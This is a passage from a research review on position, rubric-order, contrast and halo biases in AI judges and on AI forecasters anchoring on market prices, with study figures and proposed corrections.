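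Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. GPT-4's verdicts were also less stable when it gave the two answers similar scores. Arithmetic partly explains this second pattern, because a one-point shift can reverse a one-point lead but not a three-point lead. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of methods for training models with rewards, also reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

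A reversed verdict on two nearly equal answers may do little harm by itself, but the harm adds up when position is correlated with another factor, as when a company always puts its own model's answer first. Close comparisons are also common on leaderboards, where the leading models often give answers of similar quality.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a judge must always pick a winner, researchers can't determine the share of ties from its choices. If the first system wins 60% of these forced choices, the judge might see no ties and prefer the first system on 60% of pairs, or it might see half the pairs as ties and prefer the first system on 30% and the second on 20%. Researchers can tell these cases apart by letting the judge declare a tie.

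### Judging in both orders

The most common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times, and treat every other result as a tie. They also suggest putting each pair in a random order and judging it once, which takes half as many judgments. Over many comparisons, this keeps position from systematically favoring one system, but position can still decide an individual verdict.

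The stricter rule produces many ties when the judge is strongly biased. In the example with a gap of 0.4 and an order effect of −1.2, if the two verdicts are independent, the better answer would win both times on about 26% of pairs and the worse one on about 12%. The rest would count as ties, even though every pair has a better answer. If the counts above come from 1,000 pairs, about 91% of the summary pairs would be ties with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

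Another option is to average the results from the two orders. In the same example, the better answer wins 31% of the time when it comes first and 83% when it comes second, for an average of 57%. Without the order effect, it would win 60% of the time. Averaging puts the better answer ahead again but understates its lead.

The understatement grows as the order effect gets stronger. If the order effect were −4.7, as estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5, the average would be only 50.4%. The better answer would still be ahead, but it would take many comparisons to distinguish its lead from chance. Two judges with the same preference between the answers could have very different win rates because one has a stronger order effect.

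Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid. For the better answer, they are −0.8 when it comes first and +1.6 when it comes second. The average is 0.4, which equals the original quality gap and corresponds to a win rate of 60%. But one verdict in each order isn't enough to calculate log-odds, so a researcher needs either the judge's token probabilities or many comparisons.

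To check whether these remedies make a judge more accurate, Wang and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three people. GPT-4 matched the majority on 52.7% of the questions when it gave its scores before its explanation, and on 56.5% when it explained first. Averaging six such judgments in a single order raised agreement to 60.9%, and averaging three in each order raised it to 62.5%. Both methods use six judgments, and their results differ by only about one question out of 80. ChatGPT's agreement was 55.6% with six judgments in a single order and 58.7% with three in each. Much of the improvement therefore came from explaining first and averaging several judgments, and less came from balancing the order.

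Disagreement between the two orders can also show where a human check is most useful. Wang and colleagues sent people the 20% of questions on which GPT-4's repeated verdicts were most mixed, which raised agreement with the answer key from 62.5% to 73.8%. However, the answer key appears to have used these same human verdicts, so sending a random 20% would have raised agreement to about 70%. Choosing the questions by disagreement probably added about four points.

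When Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to the prompt, GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive. They kept the original prompt for most of their experiments, partly because greater consistency doesn't guarantee greater accuracy and the examples might introduce new biases.

### Estimating the order effect

DIAL extends the log-odds approach by estimating the order effect and answer quality together. It uses the same formula as the example above, with a separate order effect for each judge. Cai and colleagues then combine the judges' corrected preferences with a smaller set of human comparisons to estimate how people would rank the systems.

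The method doesn't need every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge compares answers A, B and C many times, always with A before B, B before C and C before A. If their qualities are 0.8, 0.4 and 0 and the order effect is −1.2, the log-odds that the first answer wins are:

- A before B: 0.8 − 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8
- B before C: 0.4 − 0 − 1.2 = −0.8
- C before A: 0 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −2.0

Adding the three figures cancels the quality gaps and leaves −3.6, which is three times the order effect. Subtracting the order effect from each figure then gives the quality gaps.

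This doesn't work if a company always puts its new model first and never compares the older models with each other. A strong new model and a judge that favors the first position would then produce the same results. No amount of data from this design could separate the two explanations, but showing even one pair in both orders would.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from their 21 judges on three public datasets, with every pair shown in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept only 5% of the reversed comparisons, to imitate a dataset that shows almost every pair in one order. A method that pooled the judgments and ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL remained stable. DIAL also remained stable after the researchers added eight simulated judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time regardless of content.

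The correction is most useful for existing data with an unbalanced order. One of the three datasets, PandaLM, originally showed its pairs in only one order. A researcher starting a new evaluation can balance the order from the beginning, although averaging the results would still understate the gaps.

DIAL assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair, which may not be true. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the correlation between DIAL's ranking and the true human ranking fell from 0.97 to 0.93 as the order effects became more variable, but stayed above the 0.89 from human comparisons alone. The method also discards ties, which made up 7% to 11% of judgments in the three datasets, but Cai and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they counted each tie as half a win.

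Correcting for order doesn't make a judge agree with people. Even after the correction, a statistical test consistently rejected the judges' shared ranking as a description of human preferences on the non-English prompts in one dataset. The mismatch largely disappeared when the researchers estimated the shared ranking from those prompts alone.

### Training judges to be consistent

Developers can also try to remove the bias through training, so that the judge needs only one call per comparison. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes a method called swap augmentation. The researchers trained a judge on verdicts from GPT-4 and added copies of the training examples with the two answers and their scores exchanged. The same answer won in both versions, so position did not predict the verdict in the training data.

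Swapping the order of the answers in the examples doesn't correct GPT-4's mistakes. If GPT-4 picked the worse answer because it came first, the augmented data would contain that wrong verdict in both orders. The new judge would be less likely to favor a position, but it would still learn from some wrong verdicts. A developer could reduce this problem by getting GPT-4's verdict in both orders and keeping only the pairs for which it picks the same answer both times.

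Another method is to reward the judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders, which Pan and colleagues describe as a way to reduce position bias. A judge could earn this reward by calling every pair a tie, so the training also has to reward correct verdicts.

### Scoring one answer with a rubric

Even when an AI judge scores only one answer at a time, it may have to choose the score from a list. This list is part of a rubric, a scoring guide that often describes what each score means, for example from 1 to 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing a score as a multiple-choice question and tests whether judges favor options at certain positions in the list.

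The researchers tested six open-weight models as judges of chatbot answers, stories and news summaries. Each judge scored every text ten times, with the five score descriptions in a different order each time. The orders were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on, followed by the same rotations in reverse. Each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge that always gave a text the same score would choose each position 20% of the time.

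In a second experiment, the prompt asked for several scores at once, such as coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers changed the order of these criteria and compared each criterion's average score across positions. The table shows the results for news summaries.

| Judge | First score option chosen | Last score option chosen | Average shift from criterion order (points) | Largest shift (points) | Top summary changed |
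|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.23 | 0.39 | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 33.2% |

Gemma-3-27B chose the last option almost three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. Most rubrics list scores from 1 to 5, so a judge that favors the last option would look lenient and one that favors the first would look strict. Reversing the list would reverse the effect. The judges in this experiment showed the bias even though they wrote feedback before choosing a score.

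The bias also varied with the number of options. For most judges it was weakest on scales with three or five points and stronger on scales with two or nine. Gemma-3-27B's bias was roughly twice as strong on the nine-point scale as on the five-point scale. Switching to a yes-or-no rubric to make a judge more reliable could therefore increase its position bias.

The order of the criteria can also change a judge's scores. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral between score options, but its scores shifted by an average of 0.30 points with the order of the criteria. When Qwen3.5-9B rated stories, its score for engagement was 0.52 points above its overall average when engagement came first and 0.25 points below it when engagement came fourth. The effect of criterion order was statistically significant in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion.

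The shifts in the table are differences between a criterion's best and worst positions. Chance alone would make these differences somewhat larger than zero, but it can't explain so many significant results. One possible cause is that a judge's earlier scores influence its later ones, as Stureborg and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 suggested. The new experiment did not test this explanation against others, such as a change in how the judge reads the list of criteria.

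The table's last column shows how often the highest-rated of four summaries changed when the researchers averaged scores over the ten option orders instead of over ten repeats of the usual order. Across all the datasets with competing answers, the top choice changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. This matters for developers who use a judge to pick the best of several answers or to reward a model during training.

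Some of these changes may come from broken ties rather than position bias. At a temperature of 0, repeating the same prompt gives nearly the same whole-number score each time, so several summaries will often tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractional scores that can break those ties. This may be why the top choice changed so often even for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed little preference for any position.

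### Shuffling the rubric

Averaging a judge's scores over different option orders reduces the bias, and the orders don't have to be perfectly balanced. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, scores averaged over ten random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as scores averaged over ten balanced ones. Balanced orders significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with repeating the usual order ten times. The largest gain was 0.083, and the clearest gains were mostly in strongly biased judges.

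A few orders are usually enough. Three gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, though it took as much compute as ten different orders. Shuffling the criteria also helped, but the gain was significant in only 6 of 12 combinations.

Changes to the prompt were less effective. Xu and colleagues measured how unevenly the judges favored different positions after accounting for the content of the text and each judge's general leniency. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced this unevenness by only 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check by 8%. Writing the rubric as prose increased it by 21%. Adding worked examples at both ends of the scale reduced it by 34%, the most of any prompt they tried.

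Changing the temperature barely affected the bias. More reasoning had mixed effects in the two GPT-OSS models. For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, the bias fell sharply between low and medium reasoning effort, then rose slightly at high effort.

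## Does grading many items together change the grades?

Grading many items together changes the grades. In the clearest experiments, an AI judge became less likely to accept an item right after accepting another. An item's place in a long batch also affects its score. Averaging scores over many shuffled batches usually still identifies the best item, but the averages can mislead someone who compares two groups.

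### An acceptance makes the next one less likely

Li and Ding's experiment with 30 research proposals included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three judges saw the proposals in the same 200 random orders, with the whole batch in one prompt. Gemini's acceptance rate was 6.4 percentage points lower after an acceptance than after a rejection. To find how much of such a gap is a real serial effect, Li and Ding fit a model that holds each proposal's quality fixed:

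log-odds of acceptance = quality + preceding verdict + first position + batch strictness

- **Quality** is one number per proposal, as assessed by the judge. It stays the same in every batch.
- **Preceding verdict** is added only if the judge accepted the proposal just before. It is −0.53 for Gemini, which cuts the odds of acceptance by 41%, and −1.06 for Claude, which cuts them by 65%.
- **First position** is added only for the first proposal in a batch, which has no predecessor. It is −0.53 for Gemini and +1.88 for Claude.
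- **Batch strictness** varies randomly from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 0.67 for Gemini, 0.65 for Claude and 1.08 for GPT-5.4-mini.

In a batch of average strictness, Gemini and Claude both accept a proposal of quality 1 73% of the time after a rejection. After an acceptance, Gemini accepts it 62% of the time and Claude 49%. Acceptances two and three places back also make Claude less likely to accept (coefficients of −0.38 and −0.31), so its rate falls to 32% after three acceptances in a row. GPT-5.4-mini showed the same contrast effect from the preceding verdict and the one three places back.

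Being graded first can matter even more. Li and Ding calculated how often Claude would accept each of six equally good proposals, taking into account only the verdict immediately before each one. It would accept the first 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the later ones between 51% and 54%. For Gemini, the effects of being first and of the preceding verdict nearly cancel, so its acceptance rate stays between 66% and 70% in every position.

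The differences in strictness between batches are harder to explain. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so proposal quality can't account for them. If GPT-5.4-mini would accept a proposal 50% of the time in a batch of average strictness, it would accept the same proposal only 25% of the time in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and, without refitting the model, simulated 500 sets of verdicts for the same orders. They then compared how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection followed by an acceptance, occurred one, two and three places apart in the collected and simulated verdicts. Of the 36 collected frequencies, 34 fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, which were at most 5.5 percentage points wide. Both misses were for GPT-5.4-mini. The fit is good, but the new batches contained the same proposals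 in new orders, so the check doesn't show whether the model would fit other kinds of work.

Older models showed contrast too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had four models rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch had two versions, one beginning with four or eight passages that people had rated 3 and the other with the same number rated 0. Both versions ended with the same passages, which people had rated 2. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B scored these final passages lower after the highly relevant passages than after the irrelevant ones, in all three batch sizes tested. Llama-2-70B did so only in the smallest batches. In the largest, it scored them slightly higher after the highly relevant passages, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

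### Shuffling usually finds the best item

The usual remedy is to shuffle the items, grade them in many batches and average each item's verdicts. Every item then gets about the same mix of early and late positions and of lenient and strict batches, so better items end up with higher acceptance rates. Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, the item with the highest rate is the one the judge considers best. Their proof requires a minimum gap between the top two items, because no item can follow itself and so each one follows a slightly different set of items. The required gap shrinks as the batches get longer.

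A Williams design can improve on random shuffling. It is a set of orders in which each item appears equally often in every position and equally often right after every other item. For four items, four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

In simulations with six items, one of them slightly better than the rest, the Williams design helped only when the judge's verdicts depended on position. With a simulated judge based on Claude, averaging over 18 batches picked the best item 51.2% of the time under the Williams design and 48.1% under random shuffling, compared with 17% for a random guess. With a simulated judge based on Gemini, whose acceptance rate hardly depends on position, the design produced no detectable gain. The design requires no more grading than random shuffling, but its advantage shrinks with larger batches, where the first position affects a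 smaller share of the verdicts.

### Comparing two groups can go wrong

Averages are less reliable for comparing groups, such as the outputs of two versions of a model. Suppose two groups contain two items each and have the same average quality:

| Group | Qualities | Acceptance rates | Average acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 73% and 73% | 73% |
| Varied | −1 and 3 | 27% and 95% | 61% |

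The uniform group appears to be 12 percentage points better because acceptance rates can't exceed 100%. Raising an item's quality from 1 to 3 adds only 22 points to its acceptance rate, while lowering it from 1 to −1 subtracts 46. The bias reverses when the judge rejects most items. Two items of quality −1 have an average acceptance rate of 27%, lower than the 39% average for items of quality −3 and 1.

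Li and Ding's theorem correctly predicts which group has the advantage in the example. When two groups have equal average quality and symmetric spreads, the theorem puts the gap in acceptance at roughly half the curvature of the acceptance curve times the difference between the groups' variances. The curvature at quality 1 is −0.091 and the variances are 0 and 4, so the formula predicts an 18-point advantage for the uniform group. This is larger than the actual advantage because the approximation works best for small spreads.

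The example contains no serial effect, so the same distortion would occur if the judge graded every item in a separate call. Dependence on earlier verdicts changes the shape of the acceptance curve, but the curve would be bent even without it.

Collecting more data makes a biased comparison more likely to find a false difference, because the random error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with equal average quality but very different spreads. A test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% of the time with 150. A Williams design didn't help, because it balances the order but doesn't change the curve.

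Their remedy is to use the model to estimate each item's quality, then compare the groups' average qualities. In the same simulation, a standard test based on the model gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time. But the method needs enough batches. When the simulated judge's verdicts depended on the three preceding ones and the fitted model included only one, the false-positive rate was 24.5% with 30 batches and 5.5% with 150.

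The plain averages, 73% and 61%, are the right figures for a funder who wants to know what share of each group the judge would accept. They mislead only as a measure of average quality on the log-odds scale, which gives great weight to extreme items. On that scale, the step from 99% to 99.9% acceptance is as large as the step from 50% to 91%. A few dozen batches are too few to distinguish 99% from 99.9%, so estimates for items with nearly unanimous verdicts depend partly on the statistician's starting assumptions.

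Li and Ding also tried both approaches on real verdicts. An older and a newer statistical method had each identified pairs of related terms in a collection of statistics papers. The judges decided whether 30 of these pairs, 15 from each method, were meaningful, in 160 shuffled batches. A positive difference favors the newer method.

| Judge | Difference in average acceptance | Conclusion | Difference in estimated quality | Conclusion |
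|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | Newer is better | +2.30 | Newer is better |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | Inconclusive | +1.16 | Newer is better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | Older is better | −0.18 | Inconclusive |

The model-based estimates look better because an earlier human evaluation also favored the newer method. But that evaluation comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the method, whose lead author was Li. Gemini's verdicts were also unanimous on 60% of the pairs. The table is good evidence that the choice of estimate can change the conclusion, but weaker evidence about which conclusion is correct.

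### Position in a long batch

Search companies often have a model score many passages at once. Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, tested this kind of scoring with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Amazon Nova Pro on lists of 30 or 90 passages. When they split a list into smaller batches and kept the search engine's order, the scores could peak at the start of every batch. A search engine puts the most promising passages first, which explains some decline down the list. But the first passage of one batch is normally no better than the last passage of the batch before, so the search engine's order doesn't explain a jump in scores at the start of each new batch.

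When a batch had 90 passages in random order, the models also gave relevant and irrelevant passages almost the same scores near the end of the batch, but with 30 passages they could tell them apart throughout.

Moderate-sized batches did well when the researchers reshuffled them and averaged the scores. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 90 passages per query from a legal database, measured by NDCG@10, which rates the choice and order of the top ten passages. A perfect score is 100%.

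| Passages per call | One score per passage | Average of 15 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | 46.8% |
| 30, shuffled | 43.8% | 51.3% |
| 90, shuffled | 29.0% | 45.1% |

Batches of 30 gave the best ranking after averaging and needed a thirtieth as many calls as separate scoring. But Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly worse with batches on this database (41.3% against 43.5%), though it did better with them on two public datasets.

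Korikov and colleagues suggest that varied batches lead to more varied scores, which makes averaging more useful. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, as with reordered rubrics, because a passage's score changes with the other passages in its batch and the average can be a fraction. Seeing those other passages may also help the model judge what a better passage looks like.

Grading items together may have little effect on grades in some tasks. *SEFORA* (2026) used a model to rate how similar pairs of comments on student essays were, following a guideline of almost 2,000 tokens. The model's ratings agreed with human scores about as well when it rated 50 pairs per request as when it rated one. Detailed definitions of each score may make a model less likely to compare neighboring items, but overall agreement can also stay about the same when some ratings shift slightly up and others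 slightly down.

### Grading in one continuous session

A teacher might instead submit essays one at a time in the same chat, so that every earlier essay, grade and comment stays in the context. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok-4.1-Fast graded the reports independently, in alphabetical order of file name, and in reverse order. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

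Grades from both continuous sessions differed significantly from the independent grades, but not from each other. The order still affected how students ranked. The researchers measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades rank and space the students identically:

| Comparison | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Ascending and descending | 0.53 |
| Ascending and independent | 0.37 |
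| Descending and independent | 0.51 |

Independent runs by the same model on all 180 reports correlated at 0.67 or more. Averaging three runs should normally produce a higher correlation than single runs like these, so random variation alone probably doesn't explain the lower figures in the table, and a student's standing could depend on a file name.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that independent grading agrees better with human graders, but the evidence is thin. Of the 12 reports with low human grades, the model's bottom 20% included 5 (42%) with independent grading, 4 (33%) with ascending order and 3 (25%) with descending order. The model's bottom 40% included 6 of the 12 with independent grading and also 6 with descending order.

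### Sub-scores for the same work

Asking for several sub-scores in one call is another way of grading things together. Sunkavalli measured the resulting halo on essays written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which have five sub-scores. A statistical model predicted each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. The halo is the average correlation between what remains of the sub-scores after subtracting these predictions.

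The halo averaged 0.26 across 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The test of separate calls covered only six cheaper judges. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six.

Whether AI judges show more halo than people depends heavily on the method. Sunkavalli first compared the AI judges' halo on the Brazilian essays with that of trained raters on American ones, and the AI judges seemed to have more. When both graded the same two sets of American essays, the AI judges had less. Their median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters were between 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and between 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The human raters' figures had been between 0 and 0.26 in the earlier calculation, so halo figures from different studies aren't comparable.

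*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two AI judges separated four criteria about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. Some similarity between sub-scores is correct, since a well-organized essay is often well argued.

A judge told to keep criteria separate may still do worse when it grades them all together. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges of responses to prompts with images, and instructed them not to let one criterion influence another. GPT-4o did clearly worse on every measure when it judged all the criteria in one pass instead of in separate calls. The effect on other models was uneven, so a developer would need to test the judge they plan to use.

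### Contrast or assimilation

*AMEL* appears to contradict the contrast results. It tested 12 models on 63 yes-or-no items, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. *AMEL* concludes that models shift their verdicts toward the more common earlier answer, which would be assimilation.

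Its figures don't support this. The paper defines a positive bias score as a shift toward the dominant answer, but its text treats negative scores as shifts toward "no". It reports scores of −0.113 after mostly "no" histories and +0.053 after mostly "yes" ones. By the paper's definition, "yes" became more likely after both, by 11 and 5 percentage points. The rise was about 6 points larger after mostly "no" histories, which is a contrast effect.

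A follow-up experiment measured token probabilities in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama-3.2-3B on the code questions, and its results support the definition over the text. "Yes" became more likely after both kinds of history, so at least in these two models, a run of rejections did not make the next rejection more likely than in a fresh conversation.

Other findings in *AMEL* don't depend on the direction of the shift. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, though a few would change by chance. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers had varied in a fresh conversation. Replacing the earlier evaluations with trivia questions reduced the shift from 30 to 5 percentage points in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama-3.2-3B. Earlier judgments therefore matter much more than the length of the conversation.

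In most of the evidence, a judge's grade for an item tends to move away from the quality of the other items (contrast) and toward earlier judgments of the same item (assimilation), such as sub-scores or a wrong label from an earlier classifier. One conjecture is that judges treat an earlier judgment of the same work as evidence about it, while a strong item nearby raises the standard of comparison. No experiment here tested this by varying only whether the earlier judgment concerned the same item.

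A judge might also adjust its verdicts to keep the overall acceptance rate plausible. Grant panels usually fund only some proposals, so a model that has just accepted several may be less likely to accept the next one, whatever its quality. This is a conjecture too. Both tendencies could operate within one batch. The batch-strictness term in Li and Ding's statistical model means that verdicts in the same batch lean in the same direction overall, even while each acceptance makes the next one less likely. Early verdicts might set that overall direction, but the statistical model only measures the variation and doesn't identify its cause.

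Human voters don't always show a contrast effect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyzed votes on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model. But they judged each pair of answers separately, which is quite different from grading 30 proposals in one prompt.

None of the contrast experiments separates the effect of the earlier verdict from the effect of the earlier item, because the strong proposals are also the ones that judges accept. A researcher could keep the earlier proposals fixed and change only the verdicts recorded after them. If recording an acceptance that the judge never gave made it less likely to accept the next proposal, the verdict would be the cause. Otherwise, the judge would be comparing the proposals themselves.

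## Do AI forecasters anchor on market prices and crowd forecasts?

AI forecasters usually stay close to a market price or crowd forecast given in their prompt. This is often sensible because the price tends to be more accurate than the model's own estimate. Many models would score even better if they just copied it. There is much less evidence on whether current models would also follow a wrong price.

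### Why prompts include a price

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a typical automated forecasting system. A language model writes search queries about the question, and the system retrieves news articles published before the forecast date. The model rates the articles for relevance and summarizes the most relevant ones. It then forecasts the event several times, reasoning step by step, and the system takes the median of the probabilities.

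The best AI forecasters now come close to skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

Many prompts also include a price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of 62%. Traders can profit by correcting a price they believe is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore treats prices as the best available substitute for the true probabilities, which nobody can observe. Other prompts include a crowd forecast, such as the median of many people's predictions.

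A market price summarizes a lot of news in one number, and models that don't see it often do worse than the market. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without showing them a price or letting them search the web. The models were substantially less accurate than the market, even when compared with its price on the date each model's training data ended.

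Some benchmarks withhold the market price to measure how well a model forecasts on its own. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave models only the question. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onward, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster that gave every question a probability equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216.

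### Models track the price but avoid extremes

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws its questions from Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. Its standard prompt gives every model the same news and current market prices. The published results cover 23 model configurations and 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports.

Most models did no better than the market price in their prompt, which had a Brier score of 0.187. GPT-5 scored 0.184 at high reasoning effort, a lead within the margin of error, and 0.187 in another configuration. The other 21 configurations scored worse than the market, from 0.188 to 0.303.

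Yang and colleagues also tested different prompts on a sample of 100 events. Models did best when given both news and market prices, and worst when given neither. With prices alone, they did only slightly worse on average than with both, though the quality of their forecasts varied more. Most of the useful information in the prompt therefore seems to have come from the price.

The models' forecasts generally followed market prices but were less extreme. When the market price was close to 100%, Llama 4 Scout rarely gave an equally high probability. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price across the whole range. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes forecast slightly above the price when it was between 50% and 60%, but it also forecast below the price when it was close to 100%.

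This comparison probably exaggerates the models' caution, because it includes only markets that resolved "yes". Better-informed forecasters give higher probabilities, on average, to events that happen. If market prices reflected more information than the models had, they would be higher than the models' forecasts in this sample even if the models were not overly cautious.

Other evidence also suggests that AI forecasters can be too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built mainly on OpenAI's o3 model, that tended to hedge toward 50%. The researchers corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. On 498 questions, the correction improved the system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Only 76 of those questions came from prediction markets, so the hedging doesn't seem to depend on seeing a price.

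### When the price and the forecast each add information

Alur and colleagues ran their system on the 76 market questions with and without web search, and with and without the market price. They blocked the main prediction-market sites so that the system couldn't look up the price. The table shows the Brier scores.

| | No price in prompt | Price in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
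| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model improved when it saw the price but still did worse than the price alone. With search, the system outperformed the price even without seeing it, and improved further when it saw it. These differences are small and based on 76 questions, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

To measure how much information each source contributed, Alur and colleagues looked for the weighted average of the price and the system's forecast that best predicted the outcomes. The weights had to be zero or more and add up to 1.

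| Questions | Brier score, system | Brier score, price | Best weight on system | Best weight on price | Brier score, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.106 |

On the first set, the price seemed to add almost nothing, probably because the forecasts already reflected it. The system's score of 0.075 matches that of the run that had the price in its prompt. The weight is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.58.

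On the second set, the market was more accurate than the system, but combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than questions from 1,610 separate markets would. Even so, a forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still contain information the price lacks.

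How much it helps to combine two forecasts depends on how much they differ. If w is the weight on the price and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, then

Brier score of the combination = w × price's score + (1 − w) × model's score − w(1 − w) × D

For the heavily traded markets, the published scores imply a D of about 0.043, or a typical difference of 21 percentage points between forecast and price. In a separate test on 1,750 open markets, the system had no access to prices, and its forecasts typically differed from the prices by about 23 points. The similarity of these gaps suggests that the system didn't have the price for the 1,610 questions either. If so, 0.67 is a rough estimate of how much weight a forecaster of this quality should have put on the price.

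The best weight to give the market price also changes over time. In Prophet Arena, several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but the market became more accurate than they were as the event approached. A model that always gave the price the same weight would rely on it too much early on or too little near the end.

### Why a good score can't reveal anchoring

These best weights are calculated from the outcomes, so they don't show what weights the models actually used, which are much harder to find. Suppose the price is 70% and a model's independent estimate is 50%. The table shows the final forecast for several weights on the price, using the weighted average from the discussion of sensible anchoring above. The last three columns give the expected Brier score if the true probability is 70%, 60% or 50%.

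| Weight on price | Final forecast | True probability 70% | True probability 60% | True probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.233 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.220 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| 0.75 | 65% | 0.213 | 0.243 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.290 |

Copying the market price gives a model its best score when the price is right and hurts its score when the price is wrong. A benchmark with mostly good prices will therefore reward models for following them, whether they weighed the evidence or just repeated the number. A repeated price tells a user who already has it nothing new.

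A model's final forecast doesn't show how much weight it gave the market price. If the price is 70%, a model could reach 60% by averaging the price with its own estimate of 50%. It could also have estimated 60% independently and ignored the price, or estimated 30% and given the price a weight of 0.75.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's benchmark. On market questions, the prompt includes a price from ten days before the forecast is due, so the systems' forecasts may be anchored on it.

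ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, on which higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged would score 70.9. On the same questions, ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

The market price improved forecasts in 29 of the 30 paired runs, so these models clearly used it. But when they departed from it, they made their forecasts worse on balance, so following it too closely was not their problem.

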